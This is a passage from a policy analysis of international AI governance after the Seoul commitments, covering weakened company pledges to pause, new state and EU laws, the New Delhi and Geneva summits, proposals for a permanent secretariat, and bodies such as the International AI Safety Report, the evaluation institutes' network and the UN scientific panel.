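Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). It also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. These changes may well have improved the policy, and Anthropic logged each one publicly. But it decided on all of them itself, and outside groups had to reread the policy each time to find out what the company still promised.

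Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By June, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. They were not necessarily following Anthropic, and Google's framework had depended on other developers' conduct since February 2025. Those three and Anthropic are among the six companies whose frameworks had contained all the main elements of the Seoul promise. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

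### From promises to law

When the companies made their promises in 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Two years later, parts of the promises had become law in California and New York and had entered the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act, whose duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.

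| | Frameworks | Reports of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish one by February 2025 | No deadline |
| EU code of practice | Define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | Write, publish and comply with one | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
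| New York's RAISE Act | Create and publish one | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

These rules fill several gaps in the Seoul text. Companies now have someone to report to and deadlines for reporting. California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, which Williams and Freund compare to the risk reports Anthropic publishes voluntarily. The incident rules are a particularly clear advance, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

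The laws also apply whether or not a company signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it has accepted similar duties by signing the EU code. Meta signed in Seoul but declined to sign the code, so it will have to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

California's SB 53 made the promise to publish much firmer but did less to strengthen the promise to stop. It requires a large developer to describe its thresholds and follow its own framework. But the developer still decides what the framework contains, so the law doesn't hold it to a pause that its framework never promised. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties, so it could remove the pledge to pause from its voluntary policy while SB 53 already required it to have a framework.

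Companies have also continued to make voluntary promises, including some at the New Delhi summit. In September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from six Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could see records that METR and The Midas Project can't. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord, which no government did for the Seoul commitments. But the overseer will answer to one government, and the accord doesn't cover Mistral, Samsung or the Chinese companies.

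### Decay or success by another route

The case for success rests mainly on the new laws. Anthropic says that its policy and similar ones helped to inform the rules in California, New York and the EU, and Williams and Freund call the frameworks a foundation for them. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but SB 53, much like the Seoul text, requires a published framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. Legislators also had a dozen real examples to study. Seoul's role is less clear, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks or were preparing them before the summit, and lawmakers could have copied those. The summit's own contribution was probably to make published frameworks look like normal practice by bringing in slower companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

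The evidence of decay is strongest for the most important promise, to hold back a dangerous model. Companies accepted a duty to publish much more readily than this one, and four of the leading developers have since loosened it. Each company revised its framework separately. When one said it would pause only if the others did too, a reviewer with a permanent office could have called the signatories together and asked whether they would all agree to the same condition, though it couldn't have removed the competition that Anthropic describes.

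The legal route also leaves out some of the companies that kept the fewest promises. 01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai have not published a framework, and Z.ai has taken no public position on the EU code. A European or Californian regulator can act only if these companies fall under its law. Otherwise, their Seoul promises remain overdue with no new deadline.

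## From New Delhi to Geneva: choosing hosts ahead and proposals for a secretariat

A year after Paris, governments met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit of 16 to 20 February 2026. India organised it around three "sutras", or guiding principles, which the Swiss ambassador Schneider (2026) lists in *From New Delhi to Geneva* as People, Progress and Planet. More than 90 countries signed the declaration, up from 58 in Paris. China signed again, and so did the United States, which had refused in Paris, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*.

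The declaration covers national control over AI, wider access to AI resources and infrastructure, and support for local innovation. Hickok and colleagues welcome this attention to poorer countries but complain that governments left out human rights and any means of tracking whether signatories keep their promises. Companies and governments also announced new initiatives in New Delhi, all of them voluntary. Governments risk little by signing a text with no follow-up, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence that they will act on it.

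The same gap affected the Seoul commitments. According to Hickok and colleagues, the series still has no framework for tracking promises from one summit to the next. Signatories that had still not published a safety framework therefore faced no official review in New Delhi. India, like France before it, started afresh in this respect.

India prepared its summit more openly than earlier hosts. It set up working groups, published their results, and let outside organisations run official sessions and events beforehand. The public could attend, though the organisers kept civil society groups out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke. The working groups' papers remain on an Indian government website, but no rule obliges the next host to take them up.

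### Two hosts named in advance

In June 2025, almost eight months before the New Delhi meeting, Switzerland offered to host the 2027 summit. The government told its ministries to start preparing and to work with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). MLex's *Switzerland expresses interest in hosting 2027 global AI summit* (2025) reports that Swiss officials were also asking their Indian counterparts which procedural steps would make the offer official. This suggests that the series had no settled procedure.

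By January 2026 the Swiss Federal Council had finished its preparations and secured the money, but it left the final decision to the meeting in New Delhi. According to Swissinfo, President Guy Parmelin announced there that Switzerland was ready to host and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. Hickok and colleagues still described the Emirates' role as unconfirmed in April, but by July Velasco and colleagues counted the country among the hosts already announced.

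Governments had also known the next two hosts at Bletchley Park, where they expected to meet in South Korea and then France. France still dropped much of the agenda. Naming hosts early gives them time to book venues, find money and talk to one another, but it doesn't commit them to any subject.

Switzerland's plans depend more on its successor than France's did. According to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026), Switzerland wants governments to adopt a joint declaration in Geneva and develop it further a year later, when the United Arab Emirates hosts. If the Emirates agrees, the 2028 summit will begin with a text that governments already know.

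### Plans for Geneva

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's exhibition centre. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's two priorities are to use AI for "prosperity and progress for all" and to make its use trustworthy, responsible and safe, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In August 2026 the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its delegate. She coordinates the project, looks for influential participants and helps develop possible results.

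The main event will cost about CHF 6 million, which Blick calls modest beside earlier summits. Brazil paid the climate secretariat roughly as much for its part in COP30 alone. The Swiss estimate is for the event itself, so it would not cover staff to follow up the results. Outside sponsors will add to the public money, but the government says they will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. The assurance is needed because companies that might sponsor the summit could also be discussed there.

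Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, said in July that the country wanted to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV. He called Geneva "the natural home for this work" because many international organisations are there. This is the closest a host has come to proposing a permanent arrangement, but the plans published since then describe a conference. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office, lists themed talks and open consultations as preparatory events, under the name "Road to Geneva". It doesn't mention a secretariat or a review of earlier promises.

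Rösti told an industry forum in September that the government's main aim in hosting was to show how attractive Switzerland is to AI companies, with progress in international cooperation second, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*. He favours minimal regulation and would leave most rules on trustworthy AI to the companies.

Some members of the Swiss parliament want more. In early October, members from every group in the National Council, the lower house, said that being a good host was not enough. They asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and to seek verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Their motions call for:

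- internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models;
- an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification;
- support for Swiss technical infrastructure.

In November the government said it was ready to accept these motions but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. It rejected a separate motion on international rules for severe AI risks, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The National Council has yet to vote on the motions the government supports. If they pass, Switzerland will have to push for common standards in Geneva, though other governments can still refuse them.

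Independent verification would go well beyond anything the series has done so far. But the motions, as cash.ch describes them, don't create a secretariat, and they cover new standards but not whether companies kept the promises they made in Seoul. A company that ignored its 2024 commitment could therefore still take part in discussions of the next one in Geneva.

### Longer gaps between summits

Measured from one opening day to the next, the gap between summits has more than doubled:

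| From | To | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023 | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 202 | 6.6 |
| Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Paris, 10 February 2025 | 265 | 8.7 |
| Paris, 10 February 2025 | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 371 | 12.2 |
| New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | Geneva, 21 June 2027 | 490 | 16.1 |

The June date lets Switzerland hold its summit back to back with AI for Good, a yearly event run by the UN's telecommunications agency. This is convenient for delegates and probably explains part of the wait.

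In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues wrote that holding the early summits about six months apart kept leaders interested and let governments respond quickly, but could exhaust hosts that had no permanent staff. Participants need time to carry out one set of promises before they make another, and poorer countries struggle to send delegations so often. The meetings could also become repetitive if there isn't enough time to prepare for them.

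A 16-month gap creates the opposite problem. Four days after the New Delhi summit closed, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. In September, when the next AI summit was still nine months away, the heads of several technology companies called for slower development so that people could understand the dangers better.

Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council who helped to write the motions, argues in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that AI systems become more powerful in weeks and months, not years. He is campaigning for a more ambitious summit and offers no measurements. But Anthropic's laboratory trials of biological risk also suggest a fast pace, since newer models come out before the trials finish. Under Anthropic's and California's reporting schedules, a company could publish two to five risk reports between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

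A sensible schedule would therefore separate reporting from summits. Companies could report every three months on fixed dates, officials and experts could compare the reports twice a year, and ministers or leaders could meet once a year to settle what the officials could not. The fixed dates would keep the reports coming even if a host postponed its summit. Serious incidents would need a faster channel, which the laws in California, New York and the EU already provide. The five-year timetable for climate pledges would be too slow, because a cycle that began at Bletchley Park would not end until November 2028.

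More reporting would not be useful without someone to read it. The companies that already publish risk reports use their own formats, and a summit host with a one-year term has little time to learn how to compare them.

### The Oxford proposals

The most detailed plan for a more permanent summit series is the memo by Velasco and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a month before the Paris summit. Many of its contributors knew the summits well. Henry de Zoete, for example, had led Britain's work on the Bletchley Park meeting as the prime minister's adviser. Another contributor, Don Wallace, works on policy at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the plan would bring into the core discussions.

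They set out several options for each part of the series:

| Question | Options | Preferred design | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation, competing bids, turns by region, or joint hosting | Bids from within the region whose turn it is, decided two years ahead | Governments volunteer; hosts announced to 2028 |
| Secretariat | A host's own team, a small continuing team, or an independent body | A small continuing team alongside the host's staff | Ad hoc |
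| Participation | The host's guests, a fixed membership, a core group with guests, or all countries | A core group on advanced AI and a wider group on public benefits | No agreed core group |
| Agenda | Set by the host, parallel working groups, successive hosts together, or a steering committee | Three hosts plan together, with a committee from the core group | Set by the host |
| Frequency | Yearly with continuing work, about every six months, or yearly with interim meetings | Yearly with interim technical meetings | 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva |

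Each option has a drawback. A fixed rotation is predictable but may select a host that isn't ready. Bidding rewards commitment but favours rich countries. Joint hosts can share expenses and experience, as Britain and South Korea did, but they may also disagree and stall preparations. Inviting every country is the fairest option but also the most likely to produce a vague text.

If the preferred design were applied to Geneva, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates would form a troika and plan their summits together. A few permanent staff would work with the Swiss team and keep the records, including the list of earlier promises. Some months before the summit, officials and experts from the core group would meet, in person or online, to discuss the latest science and check progress on those promises. A committee of the core group would then set the agenda for the first track, on advanced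 AI. Switzerland would choose the subjects of the second track, on the public benefits of AI, and could invite many more countries to it.

The model for the shared planning is the Council of the European Union, where three successive presidencies of six months each agree on an 18-month programme. At the present pace, 18 months would barely cover one AI summit, which is presumably why the memo's final recommendation is a roadmap over several years.

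With two tracks, France could have kept its own themes while the core group continued the work on thresholds. But hosts would keep "final authority" over the results of their own summit, so a host could let the core group discuss severe risks and still leave them out of the final statement. The G20's troika could not overrule a president either. Much would depend on whether the permanent staff could at least publish the core group's findings.

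Membership of the core group would be harder to settle. Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing countries by their AI capabilities, experts and regulations, and by whether they have jurisdiction over leading developers. Their tentative list of 15 countries and the European Union includes the United Arab Emirates, the United States and China but no country in Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part in the Bletchley Park summit.

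Switzerland isn't on the list either, and under the plan only core members could bid to host. The memo also recommends neutral venues, where rival powers are willing to meet, and Switzerland is an obvious example. If governments adopt the plan, they will need to let countries outside the core group host, or enlarge the group.

### What had changed by July 2026

Under the memo's timetable, governments were to name the next three hosts and begin setting up a secretariat within six months. Within a year they were to agree on membership, shared planning between hosts and a standard handover procedure. After that they would review how the arrangements were working.

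Progress has mainly been in choosing hosts. By February 2026, about seven months behind this timetable, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates were lined up to host. In their July update, Velasco and colleagues noted that the summits had grown and included more countries. But they found that the series still depended on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy. They again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings, so that larger public events would not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

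Their claim about long-term effect is hard to test, because the informal series did influence policy in its first year, through the Seoul commitments and the safety institutes that governments created around the early summits. Those results came while Britain was still closely involved. Since then the series has had larger audiences and less to follow up, which fits the update's diagnosis but could also reflect the change of government in Washington.

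Switzerland is trying some of the proposed practices without adopting the proposed structure. It prepared its bid with India, says it will work with the United Arab Emirates, and will invite all the former hosts. Schneider promises to build on the results of the four earlier summits and to avoid duplicating work already functioning elsewhere. He also argues that no single institution can govern AI, just as none governs all engines, and he expects many separate rules and forums. A Swiss team with that view seems more likely to connect existing bodies than to found a new one.

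Outside partners may do some of the record-keeping. DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats and is one of Switzerland's long-standing partners, develops tools for reporting meetings and preserving knowledge, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*. These tools could help a small delegation find out what earlier summits decided, but they would not give anyone the authority to ask why a promise is late.

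### The case for leaving hosts free

The Oxford memo also contains a good case against much of its own plan. Leaders give a summit prestige when they can shape it around their country's interests and industries, and negotiators can use that prestige to get promises from other governments and companies. If fixed rules leave the host with little to decide, its leader may lose interest, and others may stay away because they feel constrained.

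On this argument, political will matters more than institutional design. Governments that care about the subject can cooperate without a secretariat, and having one cannot make up for a lack of interest. The Nuclear Security Summits support this view, since few new pledges followed after the work passed from national leaders to the IAEA, even though the agency has permanent staff.

The government or organisation that houses a permanent office may also gain influence over it. China, for instance, might distrust a secretariat at the OECD. Geneva looks safer, but Rösti's interest in attracting companies shows that Switzerland, though neutral, has interests of its own. Even a fair secretariat would require negotiations over money, staff and powers, and governments might spend a year or two on these before anyone reviewed a pledge.

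These arguments are stronger against a large independent body than against a small continuing team. Most leaders still attended the nuclear series, with its agreed subject and progress reports, and the G20, with its settled order of hosts. Setting aside half a day to discuss a list of overdue promises would leave a host free to design almost everything else.

Attention from leaders is also an unreliable measure of success. BAKOM (2026) describes the Seoul summit as more modest in size and high-level attendance, and credits the Paris summit with raising the whole process to a new level. Yet Seoul achieved much more on safety than Paris. Giving hosts freedom over their summits encourages spectacle, which may make it easier to announce investments than to agree on safety.

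A host's freedom also doesn't guarantee that leaders will come. Switzerland has used its freedom to ask mainly for ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government, because Rösti thinks this will make the discussions more concrete. He may be right, since ministers are more likely to know the subject and to carry out what they agree. But the nuclear experience suggests they may bring fewer promises. Geneva will be a useful test of how much the series depends on leaders, although the longer gap and changed agenda will make the result hard to interpret.

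### Whose agenda should continue

Hickok and colleagues object to host freedom for a different reason. Governments choose hosts privately, and no one publishes an agenda for the next few years, so civil society groups find out late where to go and what to prepare for. Groups from poorer countries suffer most because they need time to raise money for travel. Even in New Delhi, where civil society groups had more sessions than before, they had little influence on the text. Hickok and colleagues want clear procedures for choosing hosts and taking outside advice, and a central body to provide continuity.

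Others have made similar complaints. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that, in consultations before the Geneva summit, participants from Asia asked whether anyone would track commitments and carry them forward at the summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) found "clear frustration" with summits that agree on principles and then fail to carry them out. People who answer such consultations are more interested in the process than most, but their complaint is specific and a small staff could deal with it.

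The Oxford plan would meet only part of this demand. It would make the choice of host predictable, but would leave that choice to a core group of leading AI countries. Groups that now complain of a private decision by a few governments could fairly object that a few governments would still decide, only under written rules.

Proposals for Geneva disagree more deeply about which subjects should continue. Hickok and colleagues want the summit to keep New Delhi's emphasis on access, inclusion and the needs of poorer countries, which they fear will fade once the series returns to Europe. Velasco and colleagues want the summit to return to advanced AI. A standing agenda could include both, but someone would have to decide how to divide a two-day summit between them. Governments have so far avoided that decision because each year's host has been free to change the subject.

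In her own essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Velasco would settle it by narrowing the summits' role. They would focus on advanced AI and work closely with government safety institutes on common tests, shared data and plans for responding to new dangers. Companies would take part directly, because a meeting reserved for states could not have produced the Seoul commitments. She also suggests giving companies and civil society equal places on planning committees, while governments keep the final decision.

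A narrower role would still need as much organisation, since Velasco also wants hosts to follow a strategy for three to five years, but it would be cheaper and easier to manage. A team of five or six people could probably track 20 companies' safety frameworks, but not every promise on jobs, energy, culture and development. A narrower role would also help hosts with small budgets, because they could continue existing work instead of inventing a new programme.

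The drawback is that some governments might stay away. More than 90 countries signed in New Delhi, and most of them have no frontier developer and no safety institute. They would have less reason to attend a summit about other countries' models unless the second track offered them something useful. China is a more immediate problem because, according to the Oxford memo, it does not belong to the international network of safety institutes. A summit that took its agenda from that network might lose one of the two governments it most needs.

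## The International AI Safety Report, the institutes' network and the UN dialogue as standing bodies

A few groups keep working on AI between summits. Researchers update the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Government institutes that test AI models compare their methods through an international network. Since 2026 the United Nations (UN) has had a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments on the subject. Each of these bodies does some of what a permanent institution would do, but none collects company pledges.

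### How researchers write the safety report

After the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and supplied staff from its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The chair has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording, under rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Each country at Bletchley Park nominated a member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but can't block them. Members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views noted in it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ireland's member published a short dissent in the interim edition, objecting to its negative tone.

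Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30, wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists read early drafts, then the advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups read a combined version. The writers considered all the comments but didn't have to accept them. The report summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations.

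| Date | Edition | Summit it preceded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris |
| 2025 | Two shorter updates, the second on 25 November | |
| February 2026 | Second full report | New Delhi |

The report outlasted two changes of summit theme mainly because the hosts controlled neither its content nor its staff. France could leave it out of the final statement but couldn't stop its publication. India was more welcoming. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword that linked AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

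The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope while summit hosts were adding subjects to the agenda. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, where the evidence is most uncertain, and to leave broader concerns to others, including the UN panel.

### The report's limits

The International AI Safety Report can cite other people's assessments of safety frameworks, but governments have never asked its writers to grade companies or pursue those that published none.

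Grading companies might also make them less frank when they comment on the writers' drafts. Nine of the 20 Seoul signatories reviewed the 2026 draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The six signatories that still had no framework at the end of 2025 did not review it, so the writers have no obvious channel to the companies that a pledge review would most need to reach.

The report depends heavily on Britain. The British government agreed to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. A year later, Britain's AISI still housed it, as the Office of the Chair confirms in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Of the 14 secretariat staff that Bengio and colleagues list, nine worked for AISI and five for Mila, the Quebec research institute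 that Bengio founded.

If a British minister ended this support, most of the writers would keep their jobs at universities and research groups, but someone else would have to recruit the next team, convene the panel and collect comments from about 30 governments. Unlike the climate secretariat, the safety report has no system of contributions from other governments to fall back on.

### A network for testing models

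The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members in July 2026 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members renamed the institutes' network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name avoids the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes. This probably made it easier for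 the Trump administration to stay in the network.

Members have run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. The results are hard to compare when institutes use different test procedures. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any one attempt, an institute that allows one attempt per task will record about 20 successes. An institute that allows ten independent attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them works, will record about 89. The two institutes could then disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

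In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. The guidance covers how to choose tests, keep settings and scoring comparable, and bring out a model's capabilities. It is for outside evaluators as well as governments. Members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

This work could help check pledges. If a company said its model was below the threshold for helping to make a biological weapon, the institutes could test that claim in a consistent way, but they would need the company's cooperation and an agreed threshold. The tests also couldn't show whether the company had followed its own procedures before release.

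### Why China's absence matters

China and the United Arab Emirates aren't members of the network. Fifteen of the 20 Seoul signatories come from network countries. Of the other five, four (01.AI, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute) were among the six companies without a framework at the end of 2025. A review by the network would therefore have the weakest links to most of the companies it needed to press for one.

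Chinese companies would also have little reason to accept the network's findings, because they would be answering to a group that includes the United States and gives their own government no say. American companies could complain that the network held them to promises their Chinese competitors could ignore. Anthropic made a similar argument about competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Full membership for China would also make it harder for the institutes to share sensitive information. In an essay for the network, Canada's institute recommends openness about testing methods but advises evaluators to withhold dangerous details, such as weapons-related test data and ways to get around safeguards. Governments may share such details with allies but are unlikely to share them with a rival. A review of published frameworks wouldn't require them, so China could join one even if the institutes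 kept their most sensitive tests to themselves.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both of its AI bodies in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel publishes a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Neither body deals with military AI.

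The Assembly gave them no dedicated budget. It asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN's digital technology office coordinates the panel's staff, with help from the ITU and from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. The staff don't direct the panel's scientific work, and the UN can't review or veto its findings.

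In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, the United Nations reported. China and Russia voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to Newsday. The panel's members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July. Its main warning is that safeguards aren't keeping up with what AI can do. It also finds that computing power is highly concentrated, with about 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 per cent in China, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The co-chairs declined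 to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In written consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was help with building national AI capacity, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States attended only at working level.

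The next session is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva AI Summit. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, taking earlier summaries into account, which gives the Dialogue a modest way to carry subjects from one session to the next. The Dialogue has a yearly schedule, but its future is not settled. The Assembly may reconsider both bodies at a review due in 2027, and participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session.

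### Whether the UN bodies may review company pledges

The resolution does not authorise the panel or the Dialogue to collect company pledges, but it does not forbid them to discuss the subject. The panel could summarise research on whether companies keep their promises, and it plans a brief on how well different governance instruments work. The Dialogue's co-chairs could put safety frameworks on the agenda, since its subjects include safe AI, transparency and accountability. However, companies do not have to file anything, and no one at the UN is responsible for asking them to.

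At the July Dialogue, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a new pledge on AI and child safety. The resolution doesn't provide for listing who joins such a pledge or checking later whether they keep it. To review pledges regularly, the UN bodies would need a clearer mandate and more staff, but not the power to punish companies.

On the seven functions, the existing bodies do best at holding regular meetings and paying staff. They are weakest at everything specific to pledges:

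| Function | Safety report | Institutes' network | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next date | An edition before each summit so far | Meetings and planned guidance | Every year; next in May 2027 |
| Next host | British secretariat | Britain coordinates; meetings move | Geneva and New York alternate |
| Unfinished business | New editions update earlier findings | Members list open questions for later work | Co-chairs consider earlier summaries |
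| Register of pledges | No | No | No |
| Common format | For evidence, not company reports | For tests, not company reports | No format for companies |
| Assessing pledges | Cites other people's assessments | Tests models, not promises | A brief on governance instruments is planned |
| Staff between meetings | AISI and Mila | Members' own staff | Borrowed from existing UN offices |

### The argument for two scientific reports

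Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single institution could produce a good international assessment of AI risks. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, drew on an expert workshop that July. The paper describes a conflict between speed and political support. Governments are more likely to accept conclusions they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the findings.

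They therefore wanted two reports. The UN would run a broad process like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments approve its policy summaries line by line. Their approval gives the findings political weight, but a full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would meanwhile publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, from a permanent home outside the UN. The two groups could share experts and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

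Two reports now exist, though not quite as Pouget and colleagues intended. The British-led report is fast, independent and narrow, as they recommended, but still lacks the permanent international home they intended. The UN panel is broad, but governments don't approve its scientists' text as they do at the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientific UN process, which they thought could weaken the treatment of AI risks without gaining the political support that government involvement brings.

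The UN panel has so far been faster than expected for a UN process, at least once it started. Governments took 17 months to go from agreeing on a panel to appointing it, but its members published a report four months after their first meeting. The British-led team produced its interim report about six months after the Bletchley Park summit.

Bengio's role in both reports helps coordinate them, and the narrower scope of the 2026 safety report seems intended to avoid duplication. Both reports also describe the same dilemma for governments, which may have to act before the evidence is clear. Because the reports share a leader, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two entirely separate groups. Coordination that relies on a shared leader is also fragile, since either body could later choose someone else.

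### Candidates for a permanent home

A pledge review has different requirements from a scientific report. Its staff must be able to contact companies, ask them all the same questions and publish the answers. They also need enough technical knowledge to recognise a framework without substance, and enough political support to continue their work after an unfavourable finding.

| Candidate | Membership | Speed | Technical skill | Washington | Beijing |
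|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 193 states | Slow to set up, yearly once running | Expert panel, borrowed staff | Opposed the panel; sent officials to the Dialogue | Supported the panel |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Yearly reports; members decide by consensus | Strong on reporting and policy | A member | A partner without a vote |
| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU | Can update technical guidance quickly | Strongest on testing | A member | Not a member |
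| One host state | One government, with invited partners | Can start as soon as it pays | Strong in Britain, less certain elsewhere | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |

The OECD has the most relevant experience. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began, it runs a system for companies to report how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. A common set of questions could cover both this code and the separate Seoul promises. Pouget and colleagues rated the OECD strong on competence and mixed on independence, resistance to political disputes and global inclusion. Its work on fossil fuel subsidies for the G20 shows both its strengths and its weaknesses. China accepted it as a reviewer, but the United States later had its own data removed. G7 support for the Hiroshima system also looks lukewarm. Ministers' officials updated the system in May 2026, but leaders didn't mention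 it in their texts at Évian the following month.

The network has better access to the models. Its American member has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test their models before release. Pouget and colleagues expected a small technical group to be less vulnerable to political disputes, and the United States has indeed stayed in the network through a change of president. But the network was moving towards measurement during that time, and publishing a list of companies that had broken their promises would strain it more than publishing guidance on test settings.

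The UN is the only candidate with both the United States and China as full members, but their membership doesn't mean they will consent to what it does. The United States objected to a panel that can only summarise research, so it would probably resist a UN office that questioned American companies. China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and they saw few clear commitments.

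A single host state could start soonest, as Britain did with the safety report. But the report has only partly brought rivals together. China has a member on its 2026 advisory panel, but the United States, which took part at Bletchley Park, doesn't. Britain would find it harder to keep either country's support if it graded their companies. Switzerland might look more neutral, but it would have to recruit technical staff or borrow them from other countries.

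Dividing the work would reduce some of these problems. The OECD could collect company reports, and the network could advise on technical claims without taking responsibility for the review. The UN Dialogue could then discuss the results with countries that belong to neither. This would be quicker than creating a new organisation. Governments would still have to choose one office to keep the list and write to companies whose reports are late, because otherwise each body could reasonably assume that the job belonged to another.

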